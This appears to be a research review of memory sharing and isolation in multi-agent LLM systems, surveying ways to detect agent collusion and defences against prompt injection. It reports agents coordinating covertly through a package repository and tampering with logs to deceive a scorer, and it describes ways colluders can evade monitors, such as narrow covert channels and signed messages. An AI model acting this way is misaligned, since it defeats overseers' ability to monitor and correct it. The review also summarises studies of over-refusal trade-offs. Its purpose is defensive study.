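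Many safeguards against human collusion depend on the conspirators having separate interests. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing its cartel with other manufacturers to European regulators. Idowu and colleagues suggest offering agents similar rewards for reporting collusion. But copies of a model that all want the same outcome have no reason to betray one another for a reward, and they need no threat of punishment to cooperate. Laffont and Martimort's result also depends on each regulator pursuing their own gain, so dividing supervision between two copies of one model may achieve less than dividing it between two people.

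AI agents are also harder to punish than people. A company can dismiss a dishonest employee and warn others about them, but a developer can slightly modify a sanctioned agent and release it under a new name. Compartmentalization may also interfere with other safeguards. Idowu and colleagues warn that an agent with restricted communication may be unable to report collusion, and that scattering the evidence across many systems can make monitoring prohibitively expensive.

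## Does compartmentalization make collusion among agents easier to detect?

Keeping agents apart helps a monitor because any contact between them becomes suspicious. If two agents share a log and both use the same odd phrase, one of them probably read it there. The shared phrase is harder to explain innocently if the operator has forbidden contact and closed the known routes.

### Planted markers

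An operator can test whether information passes between agents by giving one agent a piece of text that no other agent has. Suppose the operator puts a randomly generated reference code, "k7q2xd", in the searcher's copy of the tender document. If the code later appears in the analyst's notes, information has passed from the searcher to the analyst. The analyst is very unlikely to have guessed the code, because a string of six lower-case letters and digits has 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible values.

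Security engineers call such a string a canary. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) put canaries among the login credentials of personal agents and ran 406 simulated attacks. A program searched nine kinds of output for the canaries, including replies, outgoing messages, memory files and logs. The experiment looked for leaks from single agents, but the same search would work for leaks between isolated agents.

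A marker code can be strong evidence of collusion even if colluders rarely copy it. Suppose one pair of agents in 1,000 colludes, and a colluding pair passes the code on only 1% of the time. Finding the code is then about 22 million times as likely if the pair is colluding as it would be through a lucky guess. Not finding it lowers the probability of collusion only from 0.1% to 0.099%, because 99% of colluding pairs wouldn't have copied it either.

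When a code from the searcher's notes appears in the analyst's work, it shows that information passed between the two agents, but not why. A document cache could have carried the code without either agent trying to communicate, so the operator still has to trace the route. The test also depends on isolation, because if the analyst is allowed to read the searcher's notes, the code can be expected to appear in its work.

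Markers fail when an agent leaves them out or rewords them. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested two security tools, Vigil and Rebuff, which put a marker at the start of a model's hidden instructions and raise an alarm if the marker appears in an answer. With their default settings, neither tool detected any of the leaked instructions. The model sometimes repeated the instructions without the marker.

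*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents to their owners. The method adds markers that survive rewording, such as a caller's angry mood. Because many callers are angry, it looks for a combination of details. An operator could similarly give the searcher ten unusual facts. If each fact had a 10% chance of appearing in an unrelated agent's work, independently of the others, eight or more would appear together about once in 2.7 million cases. The operator could therefore detect contact between the searcher and its partner even if two of the ten facts were missing from the partner's work.

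### Matching mistakes

A monitor can also look for agents that make the same mistakes. Suppose again that one pair in 1,000 colludes and that colluding agents always give the same wrong answer. When two innocent agents are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer with probability *m*. After *n* matching wrong answers in a row, the probability of collusion is

*P* = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × *m*ⁿ)

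If isolated agents give the same wrong answer 20% of the time by chance, as they would when picking at random from five wrong options, ten matches make collusion nearly certain. If the agents run on the same model and match 60% of the time without colluding, the probability of collusion after ten matches is only about 14%.

| How often innocent agents match | Probability of collusion after ten matches | Matches needed for 99% |
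| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 99.99% | 8 |
| 60% | 14% | 23 |
| 90% | 0.3% | 110 |
| 97% | 0.1% | 378 |

The 60% figure may be too low for copies of one model, because it is an average across pairs of different models in Kim and colleagues' study of correlated errors. Two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, did so on 99.9%.

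Isolation helps by lowering *m*. Agents that copy from a common log might match 90% of the time, so ten matches would be almost no evidence of collusion. Separating their memories might lower the rate to 60%, but their common training prevents it from falling much further. Using questions with more possible wrong answers would also lower *m*. Kim and colleagues found a rate of 42% on a leaderboard where most questions had ten options, and at that rate ten matches would give an 85% probability of collusion.

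These figures assume that the questions are independent. Suppose the ten questions come from two tables, five from each, and innocent agents either misread a whole table the same way or don't match on it at all. Ten matches then count as only two, and even with *m* at 20%, the probability of collusion falls from 99.99% to 2.4%.

Colluders could also coordinate less often. If they coordinate on one answer in five and otherwise answer as usual, their match rate rises only from 60% to 68%. A monitor would then need, on average, about 840 questions that both agents got wrong to be 99% sure they were colluding. If their match rate without collusion were 20%, it would need about 170.

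The number of comparisons also matters, because a group of 1,000 agents contains 499,500 pairs. If innocent agents match on 60% of their shared mistakes, about 3,000 innocent pairs should match on all of their first ten. At a 20% match rate, the expected number is 0.05.

An operator therefore needs to know how often the actual models make matching mistakes on the actual tasks without colluding. *AgentTell* (2026) measures something similar when it tests whether a web-browsing agent's choices reveal a secret the agent has read. In the main condition, the agent reads the secret on one page and then makes a choice on another. In the control condition, it goes straight to the second page, so any match with the secret is a coincidence. The researchers try every possible secret and shuffle the options, in case the agent favours one regardless of the secret. For collusion, the equivalent control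 would be to run the agents on the same tasks with no way to exchange information, and count how often their mistakes still match.

### Evidence scattered across logs

Separate memories also split the evidence of collusion across the agents' logs. Suppose five agents each leave one clue that is four times as likely if they are colluding as if they are not. A monitor that reads one agent's log can raise its estimate of the probability of collusion only from 0.1% to 0.4%. If the clues are independent, a monitor that reads all five logs can raise its estimate to 51%, because the five clues together are 1,024 (4⁵) times as likely under collusion.

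*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an orchestrator splits a harmful task so that no sub-agent's record reveals the harm but the combined records do. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested monitors on hard hacking tasks spread over many agents and user accounts. At modest false-alarm rates, a standard monitor caught only 20% of these attacks, but essentially all attacks that split the work into a sequence of requests. A monitor that kept a record across agents caught the distributed attacks 30% earlier than standard monitors and added negligible delay to about 99% of traffic.

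In that experiment, one attacker directed all the agents. It shows what a monitor loses by reading logs separately, but not how often a monitor would catch agents that had decided to collude on their own.

Without a common log, an auditor may have only the team's final output. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured what such an audit misses. A coordinator and its workers handled private data in 1,000 scenarios, using GPT-4o and other models of that period. Data that the task did not require appeared in the final output in 27.2% of runs. When the researchers also checked the agents' messages and shared memory, they found leaks in 68.9% of runs. The researchers report that auditing only the outputs misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the difference between the two rates, and an output-only audit would miss about 61% of the runs with a leak. These leaks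 were careless disclosures rather than collusion, but colluding agents could also reveal things in their messages that do not appear in their final output.

Isolation may also lead agents to coordinate where nobody is watching, as when OpenAI's agents used a package repository to exchange messages. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents also tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to deceive the scorer. A log is therefore reliable evidence only if the agents it covers cannot change it.

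### Separate agents under one monitor

The operator can hide agents' records from one another while still letting the monitor read them. In the five-log example, the monitor would still reach 51%, even though no agent could read another's log. Innocent agents would also have fewer reasons to match, so the operator would get both advantages.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* proposes merging all the agents' records in chronological order. Every message between agents then appears twice, once as sent and once as received. A message that appeared only once would suggest that a record was missing or altered. If reading everything is impractical, the orchestrator's record is the natural place to start, because it contains every request sent to the sub-agents.

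This answers the objection about scattered evidence, provided that the operator runs all the agents and has recorded every route between them. Operators can easily overlook a route, as the package repository shows. And no single operator runs all the agents when agents from different organisations interact, for example in an online market. No organisation can inspect another's models, and each may see only some of the messages.

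*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a monitor for covert collusion. Steganalysis is the search for hidden messages in ordinary-looking material. The monitor would look across repeated runs for statistical links between what agents write and what happens, such as which bidder wins, then shuffle the agents' identities to see how strong a link arises by chance. It would also check the timing of messages and the pattern of tool calls. Ghanem plans to test it against colluders that keep changing their secret code to avoid detection, but every number in the results tables is a placeholder, so nobody yet knows how well it works.

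The paper's theory is still useful. Suppose a monitor may raise false alarms at rate *α* and sees a share *ρ* of the colluders' messages. Its detection rate is then at most

*α* + √(*ρε*/2)

where *ε* measures how much the colluders' visible behaviour differs from normal behaviour (their relative entropy, in statistical terms). With *α* = 1% and *ε* = 0.02, a monitor that sees everything can catch at most 11% of collusion. If it sees a quarter of the messages, the limit is 6%. The formula assumes that each message adds its own share of the evidence. If the evidence lies only in the combination of two agents' messages, a monitor that sees just one agent's messages may learn nothing.

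Even a complete record may not be enough to detect collusion. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues found in *Who Else Is In?* (2026) that agents can sometimes coordinate in text that a monitor reads but does not flag.

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, gives a theoretical reason why narrowing a covert channel may not prevent collusion. Lampson advised designers to narrow any covert channel they cannot close, but if both agents know which fact matters most, they can use the remaining capacity to send it. For example, an agent bidding for a bus maker might need to know only whether the city's maximum price is above €500,000. Another agent could send the answer in one bit, and that message would not contain a planted marker.

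According to Schroeder de Witt, a narrow channel limits the harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender isn't strategically choosing what to leak, the agents lack the common knowledge to settle on a harmful fact, or the channel is too narrow to carry even that fact. Copies of one model probably don't meet the second condition, since they tend to pick out the same things.

Schroeder de Witt also warns that planting bait and having an overseer pose as a colluder may both stop working. An overseer cannot impersonate an agent whose partners check signatures, and the agents on OpenAI's message board were signing messages within a week of setting it up. Schroeder de Witt shows that monitoring can fail but does not estimate how often it would.

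### Looking inside the models

A monitor that cannot rely on the agents' text may be able to examine their models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. It can do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise some property from these numbers. A probe needs access to every agent's model but doesn't need the agents to share a memory, so it suits isolated agents run by one operator.

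*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tests called NARCBench. In the basic task, four agents discuss a case and vote between two options. In half the runs, two of them first meet in a private channel and agree to push the worse option. The researchers trained a probe on the agents' activations during the public discussion and used it to give each agent a suspicion score. They compared five ways of judging the whole group, such as taking the highest score, or subtracting the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

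The table shows the result of the best method for each model. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Task | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Committee votes, as in training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
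| Card game with hidden signals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Other new tasks | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The probes' most impressive result is on the card game, because they had not been trained on it and the signals were hard to find in the text. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples from the committee task, caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs. But the probe results come from the best of five methods, and an operator would have to choose one in advance. With GPT-OSS-20B, the five methods' scores on the card game ranged from 0.40 to 0.99.

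Detection was weaker on the other new tasks, which included sabotaging code reviews and manipulating a stock price. With Llama agents and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method caught 38% of colluding groups. If one group in 1,000 colluded, only about one alarm in 27 would be genuine. The best score on these tasks also fell from 0.88 with four Qwen agents to between 0.64 and 0.74 with eight, depending on how many colluded.

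The probes did worse still when nobody had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues used a setting in which two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved anyway. The five methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73. The researchers are not sure how many of these approvals were deliberate collusion rather than poor judgement.

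In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found that every colluder in NARCBench had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore have achieved the earlier high scores, or even a perfect score, by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it.

To test whether detectors can tell colluders from agents that refuse to collude, Mohsin and Rahman ran 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, mostly with Qwen3-14B. The refusers received the same instruction as the colluders, plus a sentence saying that they had decided not to go along, and then refused in the private channel. A probe trained with NARCBench's method could not tell the two groups apart, with an AUROC of 0.46. A second published method, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt because its code was unavailable, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.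 It also flagged 76% of agents that had used a private channel to coordinate honestly.

A new probe, trained with refusers among the innocent examples, separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and caught 86% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But the probe's AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed. Some of that drop may come from giving the probe unfamiliar input. Similar tests with two other models and with code reviews gave AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.80, so the instruction seems to account for most of the signal but not all of it.

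The researchers also gave agents the instruction and let them decide whether to follow it. A probe trained to distinguish agents that joined from those that refused still had an AUROC of 0.73 without the instruction, so the activations contain some trace of the decision. The best version caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

A probe that detects instructions can still be useful, for example when an attacker has planted an instruction that the operator cannot see. The probe trained with refusers also detected agents whose collusive goal came from extra training, with no instruction (an AUROC of 0.995). However, its alarm threshold didn't carry over, and it flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups as well as every group with the hidden goal.

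Testing a monitor after the agents vote can make it look better than it is. A rule that flagged any group with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990, but it could be used only after the vote. For two language models that read the public discussion, the AUROC was 0.67 before the vote and 0.97 after it.

Part of the reason is that the public discussion often contained little evidence of collusion. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. The best detector Mohsin and Rahman could build from public positions caught 5% of all attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. However, the attempts without public argument mostly failed, and they made up only 19% of the successful ones. A monitor limited to public text would therefore miss many attempts, but a smaller share of the successful ones.

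Plain text sometimes reveals collusion better than a probe does. On another group's recordings of agents that colluded without instructions, the probe did no better than guessing, while a classifier that only counted words reached 0.89, because the agents had discussed their plan openly. In a similar setting, however, Rose and colleagues found that agents wrote out such reasoning in only 2 of 229 cases. An operator cannot know in advance whether colluding agents will discuss their plans openly, so a readable log is still worth keeping alongside a probe.

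Neither study compared shared with separate memories. But the false alarms for honest private coordination suggest that compartmentalization could help a probe if the rules forbid all private contact. Honest agents would then have no reason to coordinate in private, so a probe's reaction to private agreement would be stronger evidence of collusion.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have tested how separating agents affects how often a monitor detects their collusion. Nakamura and colleagues added a private channel in their COLOSSEUM audit but didn't compare detection with and without it. The study of distributed attacks varied what the monitor remembered, but all the agents served one attacker.

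A suitable experiment would separately vary whether the agents share a memory and whether the monitor reads their records one at a time or all together. If contact between agents is good evidence of collusion, a monitor that reads all the records together should detect more collusion among isolated agents than among agents that share a memory. If scattered evidence is the bigger problem, isolation should greatly reduce detection when the monitor reads one record at a time. Repeating the comparison with different models would show how much the agents' common training weakens the evidence from matching mistakes.

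The agents should be free to refuse, and the honest groups should include some that were told to collude but refused. Following Mohsin and Rahman, researchers should require the monitor to decide before the outcome is known, and they should count failed collusion attempts too. They should also leave open a side route, such as a document cache, and record its use without telling the monitor, to see whether isolated agents move their coordination there. Distinguishing a 60% detection rate from a 50% one would take about 390 collusion attempts in each of the four conditions.

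The detection rate alone would not show which arrangement is safer, because isolation may also stop some collusion from succeeding. Suppose that with shared memory, 60 of 100 attempts succeed and the monitor catches 70% of those, so 18 go unnoticed. Suppose that with isolated agents, 20 of 100 succeed and the monitor catches 40%, so 12 go unnoticed. In this example, isolation makes collusion harder to detect but still reduces how much goes unnoticed.

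## Which designs lie between full sharing and full isolation, and what do they cost?

An operator can decide what to share entry by entry, instead of sharing or isolating the whole memory. In the bus team, the searcher's rough notes could stay private while checked prices go into a common table. The aim is to limit how far mistakes and planted text spread while keeping the benefits of sharing, such as the rise in completed harmless tasks in one of Hagag and colleagues' teams.

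### Permissions on each entry

The simplest of these designs attaches to every entry a list of the agents that may read it and a list of those that may change it. When an agent searches the memory, the program returns only the entries that agent may read. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes keeping every entry private until someone authorizes sharing, and logging each agent's access separately.

Limiting which agents can write to shared memory helps against mistakes and planted instructions. If only the analyst can edit the price table, a web page can affect the table only through the analyst. These limits do less against collusion, because two agents with access to the same entry can still use it to coordinate, although a monitor can examine the access log.

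Permissions work only if the program enforces them on every route into the memory. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tests only MemClaw, a commercial memory service its authors built. MemClaw divides a customer's agents into fleets. An agent with low privileges could read another fleet's entries, which should have been blocked, by requesting them by identifier. The program checked which customer the agent belonged to but not which fleet. The developers fixed this the next day, and 36 further attempts failed.

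The results for searches are harder to interpret. In one experiment, searches restricted to one fleet still returned another fleet's entry in 72 of 164 attempts. In another, agents outside the fleet found nothing in 80 attempts.

Permissions also do not control what an agent reveals in its own words. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) studies a chain in which each agent has a secret and passes its output to the next. It proves that if each output reveals at most *ε* bits about that agent's own secret, the last of *N* outputs reveals at most (2ᴺ − 1)*ε* bits about all the secrets together. With five agents and *ε* = 0.1, the bound is 3.1 bits.

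This limit seems looser than it needs to be. If each agent learns about earlier secrets only from the output it receives, and its other inputs are independent of them, it can add at most its own 0.1 bits, for a total of 0.5 bits. But colluding agents could break that assumption by sharing a key. One could then encrypt its secret so that its output reveals nothing by this measure, and the other could decrypt it.

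### Checking before sharing

Agents can also work in private and share only what has passed a check. The searcher writes a price in a private note, and a checker compares it with the price in the tender document. If they match, the program copies the price into the common store, along with the checker's name and a link to the document. Otherwise the note stays private.

Suppose the agents write 100 notes, of which 10 are wrong. A checker that catches 8 of these and rejects 5 good notes lets through 85 good notes and 2 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.3%. If the checker runs on the same model as the writers and catches only 4, the error rate is 6.6%. Either way, the team loses 5 good notes, pays for 100 checks and waits for each one.

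*PerMIT* (2026) uses a similar step against planted instructions. Entries in its memory cannot change once written, so an untrusted note stays untrusted. Confirming the note creates a new, trusted entry, and this is the only way for untrusted text to reach the model that plans the agent's actions. The design therefore depends on who or what confirms the notes. A language model in that role could itself obey the planted text, and a writer and a checker that collude could approve each other's false entries.

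### Tracing and withdrawing

A check will miss some errors, so an operator also needs a way to undo them. If the provenance of every entry includes links to the entries it came from, the program can use those links to find the cost table and draft report that relied on a wrong price, withdraw both and have the agents redo them. This helps with mistakes and planted text once someone has found them. If agents collude, the operator can use provenance to see who wrote each entry, but can't determine their intent from it.

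MemClaw stored such links reliably in a test of 50 chains of four entries each. It returned every chain complete, with the right writer for each entry, at about 0.3 seconds per link. But the test program supplied the links itself. In practice, an agent may read ten entries and write a summary that draws on two of them, with no record of which two. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) identifies this as a central difficulty, because models paraphrase and combine what they read.

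Linking the summary to all ten retrieved entries is the safe choice, but the number of suspect entries then grows quickly. If 5% of a store traces back to one bad page and an agent retrieves ten entries at random, its next note has a 40% chance of tracing back to that page too (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Withdrawing everything linked to the page would soon remove much of the store.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) instead estimates how much each entry influenced the new one, for example by asking another model, and counts only links above a threshold. An entry inherits distrust from an outside source if every link between them is strong enough. The threshold has to be low enough for long chains. In one of the paper's scenarios, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one is 30% weaker, so the fifth has a weight of only 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 would count the first link but not the fifth,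 so the entry after the fifth link would not inherit the distrust.

Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage with a system that only signs entries to prove who wrote them. Signatures failed against two of three kinds of attack, including one in which an agent summarizes planted text and signs the summary as its own. MemLineage stopped all three, but in a scripted test without real language models. With a real model set up to be vulnerable, attacks succeeded in all six banking cases without MemLineage and in none with it. Six cases are too few to estimate how often MemLineage would fail.

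Withdrawing an entry also gets harder once other agents have copied it into memories that the operator does not control, and no link can reverse a payment or unsend an email. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found much more research on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it. They describe rollback, the ability to return a memory to an earlier state, as the rarest capability.

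### Old facts and conflicting writes

Some entries, such as prices, are correct when an agent writes them and become wrong later. An expiry date limits how long agents use an old entry, but they must look up the information again when it expires. Expiry also limits planted text, since an infection in Gu and colleagues' model dies out if agents lose it fast enough. Copies should inherit the original's expiry date, because otherwise an agent can renew an entry indefinitely by rewriting it.

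The program can also replace an old fact when a new one contradicts it. MemClaw stores each fact as a subject, a property and a value, such as the bus, its price and €450,000, so it can detect a second value for the same property. In all 90 cases where it accepted both conflicting entries, it marked the older one as outdated. However, it had already rejected 206 of the 400 test entries, mostly as duplicates. "The bus costs €450,000" and "The bus costs €540,000" are almost the same text, so a duplicate filter can discard the correction. Some of the rejections may instead reflect repetitive wording in the test. The paper suggests checking for contradictions before duplicates.

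If newer facts replace older ones, an attacker or a mistaken agent could overwrite a correct price just by writing later, so replacement also needs permissions or checks.

Agents can also corrupt a shared memory when none of them has made a mistake. Suppose a shared file shows €1,000,000 left in the budget. The analyst reads it and reserves €540,000 for a bus, while another agent reads the same figure and reserves €300,000 for chargers. The analyst changes the balance to €460,000, then the other agent overwrites it with €700,000, although only €160,000 is left.

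Databases prevent this by numbering the versions of an entry. An agent can save its change only if the entry is still at the version it read. Otherwise, it has to read the entry again and redo its work, which happens more often as more agents write to the same entry. Separate memories avoid the overwriting, but somebody still has to combine the two reservations.

### A trust label that travels with the text

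Information-flow control, which grew out of rules like those of Bell, LaPadula and Biba, gives each text labels that are inherited by any text made from it. In the simplest version, described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), one label marks a text as trusted or untrusted, and another marks it as public or secret. A text made from others is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and secret if any is secret.

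*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that checks these labels before an agent uses a tool. One of its rules allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if all the information that influenced it is trusted.

Suppose the city lets its agents pay deposits to bus makers. An attacker hides a line on a web page saying that a €50,000 deposit is due to a certain account. The table shows the label at each step from the page to the payment.

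| Step | Label |
| --- | --- |
| The web-reading agent opens the page | The page is untrusted, because an outsider wrote it |
| The agent stores a note about the deposit | The note inherits the untrusted label |
| The planner reads the note | Everything the planner writes from now on is untrusted |
| The planner tells the payment agent to pay | The instruction is untrusted, although it comes from the city's own planner |
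| The payment agent tries to send the money | The program sees the untrusted label and blocks the payment |

Nobody has to recognise the attack for this to work. But the program would block a genuine invoice from the same page too.

FIDES reduces this drawback by keeping untrusted text away from the planner. The planner receives only a placeholder for the note, so its context stays trusted. A second model, which has no tools, can read the note and answer a question about it. If the answer can only be yes or no, the operator may decide that the planner can safely act on it. The planner could then use the second model to check whether a deposit is due, and take the amount and account number from the city's own records. An attacker might still get a deposit paid too early, but could not redirect it.

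The label also has to stay attached whenever agents pass on or save the text. Ouyang and Hou point out that FIDES loses its labels when an agent saves a summary to long-term memory. If the planner read the web agent's saved note a week later, the note would look like the team's own work.

Labels can also disappear in messages between agents. In CaMeL, a 2025 system, one model writes a plan from the user's request before it sees any outside data. A second model processes the data but cannot use tools, and a program tracks where each value came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents, each with this protection, by asking them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database still caused them to send the data to an outside address. The orchestrator had put the summary into its message to the agent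 that sends notifications, and that agent treated the whole message as a trusted request.

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into instructions and data. The instructions must not depend on anything a tool returned, and the data goes through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model has no access to. In the bus example, the payment agent's planning model would never receive the text from the web page.

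This is a case of what Jing and colleagues call a loss of isolation at a boundary. Their survey sorts failures by which of five boundaries breaks first. Four lie between an agent and its user, its tools, the execution of its actions, and other agents, and the fifth lies between the whole system and its environment. They suggest that dividing memory and privileges may protect teams for longer than filtering prompts, but they base this on trends in the literature, not a direct comparison.

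### What the label misses

A trust label records where a text came from, not whether it is true. If the searcher misreads the price in the city's own tender document, the wrong figure inherits the document's trusted label and the payment goes through. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models make such mistakes even when all their data is trusted. A false claim from a web page can also end up in a report, unless the operator treats writing the report as a consequential action.

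Collusion between trusted agents also passes the check. If two agents agree to approve a faulty invoice, they may use only trusted documents and each other's trusted messages. Secrecy labels can stop one from sending the other a confidential figure. But FIDES controls only direct flows of information, so an agent could still signal by choosing which tools to use and in what order.

### What the protection costs

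Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. Using GPT-4o, they counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its label checks switched off, and none on either system with the checks on. The result of zero depends partly on the researchers having marked as untrusted every kind of field that the benchmark's attacks used. A real operator would have to guess which fields an attacker might choose.

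The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks provided the security, and hiding untrusted text recovered some of the lost tasks, except in travel. The rules made some losses unavoidable, since many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Others occurred because GPT-4o had trouble with placeholders. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

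Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the AgentDojo tasks among teams of agents and tried 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, but the researchers warn that in a large competition, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested.

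*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of unprotected agents. In newer results on a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, however, protecting each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Protecting the messages between agents lowered it by only another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for the strongest two. Most of the drop therefore comes from making agents plan before they have seen the data, and it shrinks as models improve.

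Multi-CaMeL covers only teams in which each agent takes orders from a single superior. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory to future work. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists other systems that extend label tracking. NeuroTaint follows untrusted influence through both models and ordinary programs, and Agent-Sentry checks whether that influence has reached the details of a sensitive action.

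### The security tax

A less demanding defence is to make the agents more suspicious, but they may then refuse reasonable requests from one another. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski et al., 2025) measured this trade-off in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. Shortly after they began work, one agent received a message designed to make the team cause an explosion.

The researchers tried two kinds of safety instructions and two "vaccines", which are false memories of having handled a different malicious request safely. In a separate test, they asked individual agents to do something unusual but harmless. The table shows averages for five OpenAI models from 2024.

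| Defence | No explosion | Harmless request accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to resist and stop the spread | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Both kinds of instructions made the laboratory safer but the agents much less cooperative. The false memory of warning others protected the laboratory about as well without measurably reducing cooperation, so greater safety does not always require less cooperation. Each figure for explosions comes from 180 simulations, which is enough to distinguish 90.0% from 76.7%, but not 83.3% from 76.7%. Results also varied between models. The memory of simply refusing did not help GPT-4o mini, whose team caused an explosion in half the simulations with or without it.

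A vaccine is a limited form of shared memory, since the operator writes the same entry into every agent's history. The experiment shows that such an entry can help agents resist one kind of attack, but not how it affects their teamwork. Peigné and colleagues measured cooperation by whether single agents accepted odd requests that they might rarely receive in practice, rather than by how much research the laboratory completed.
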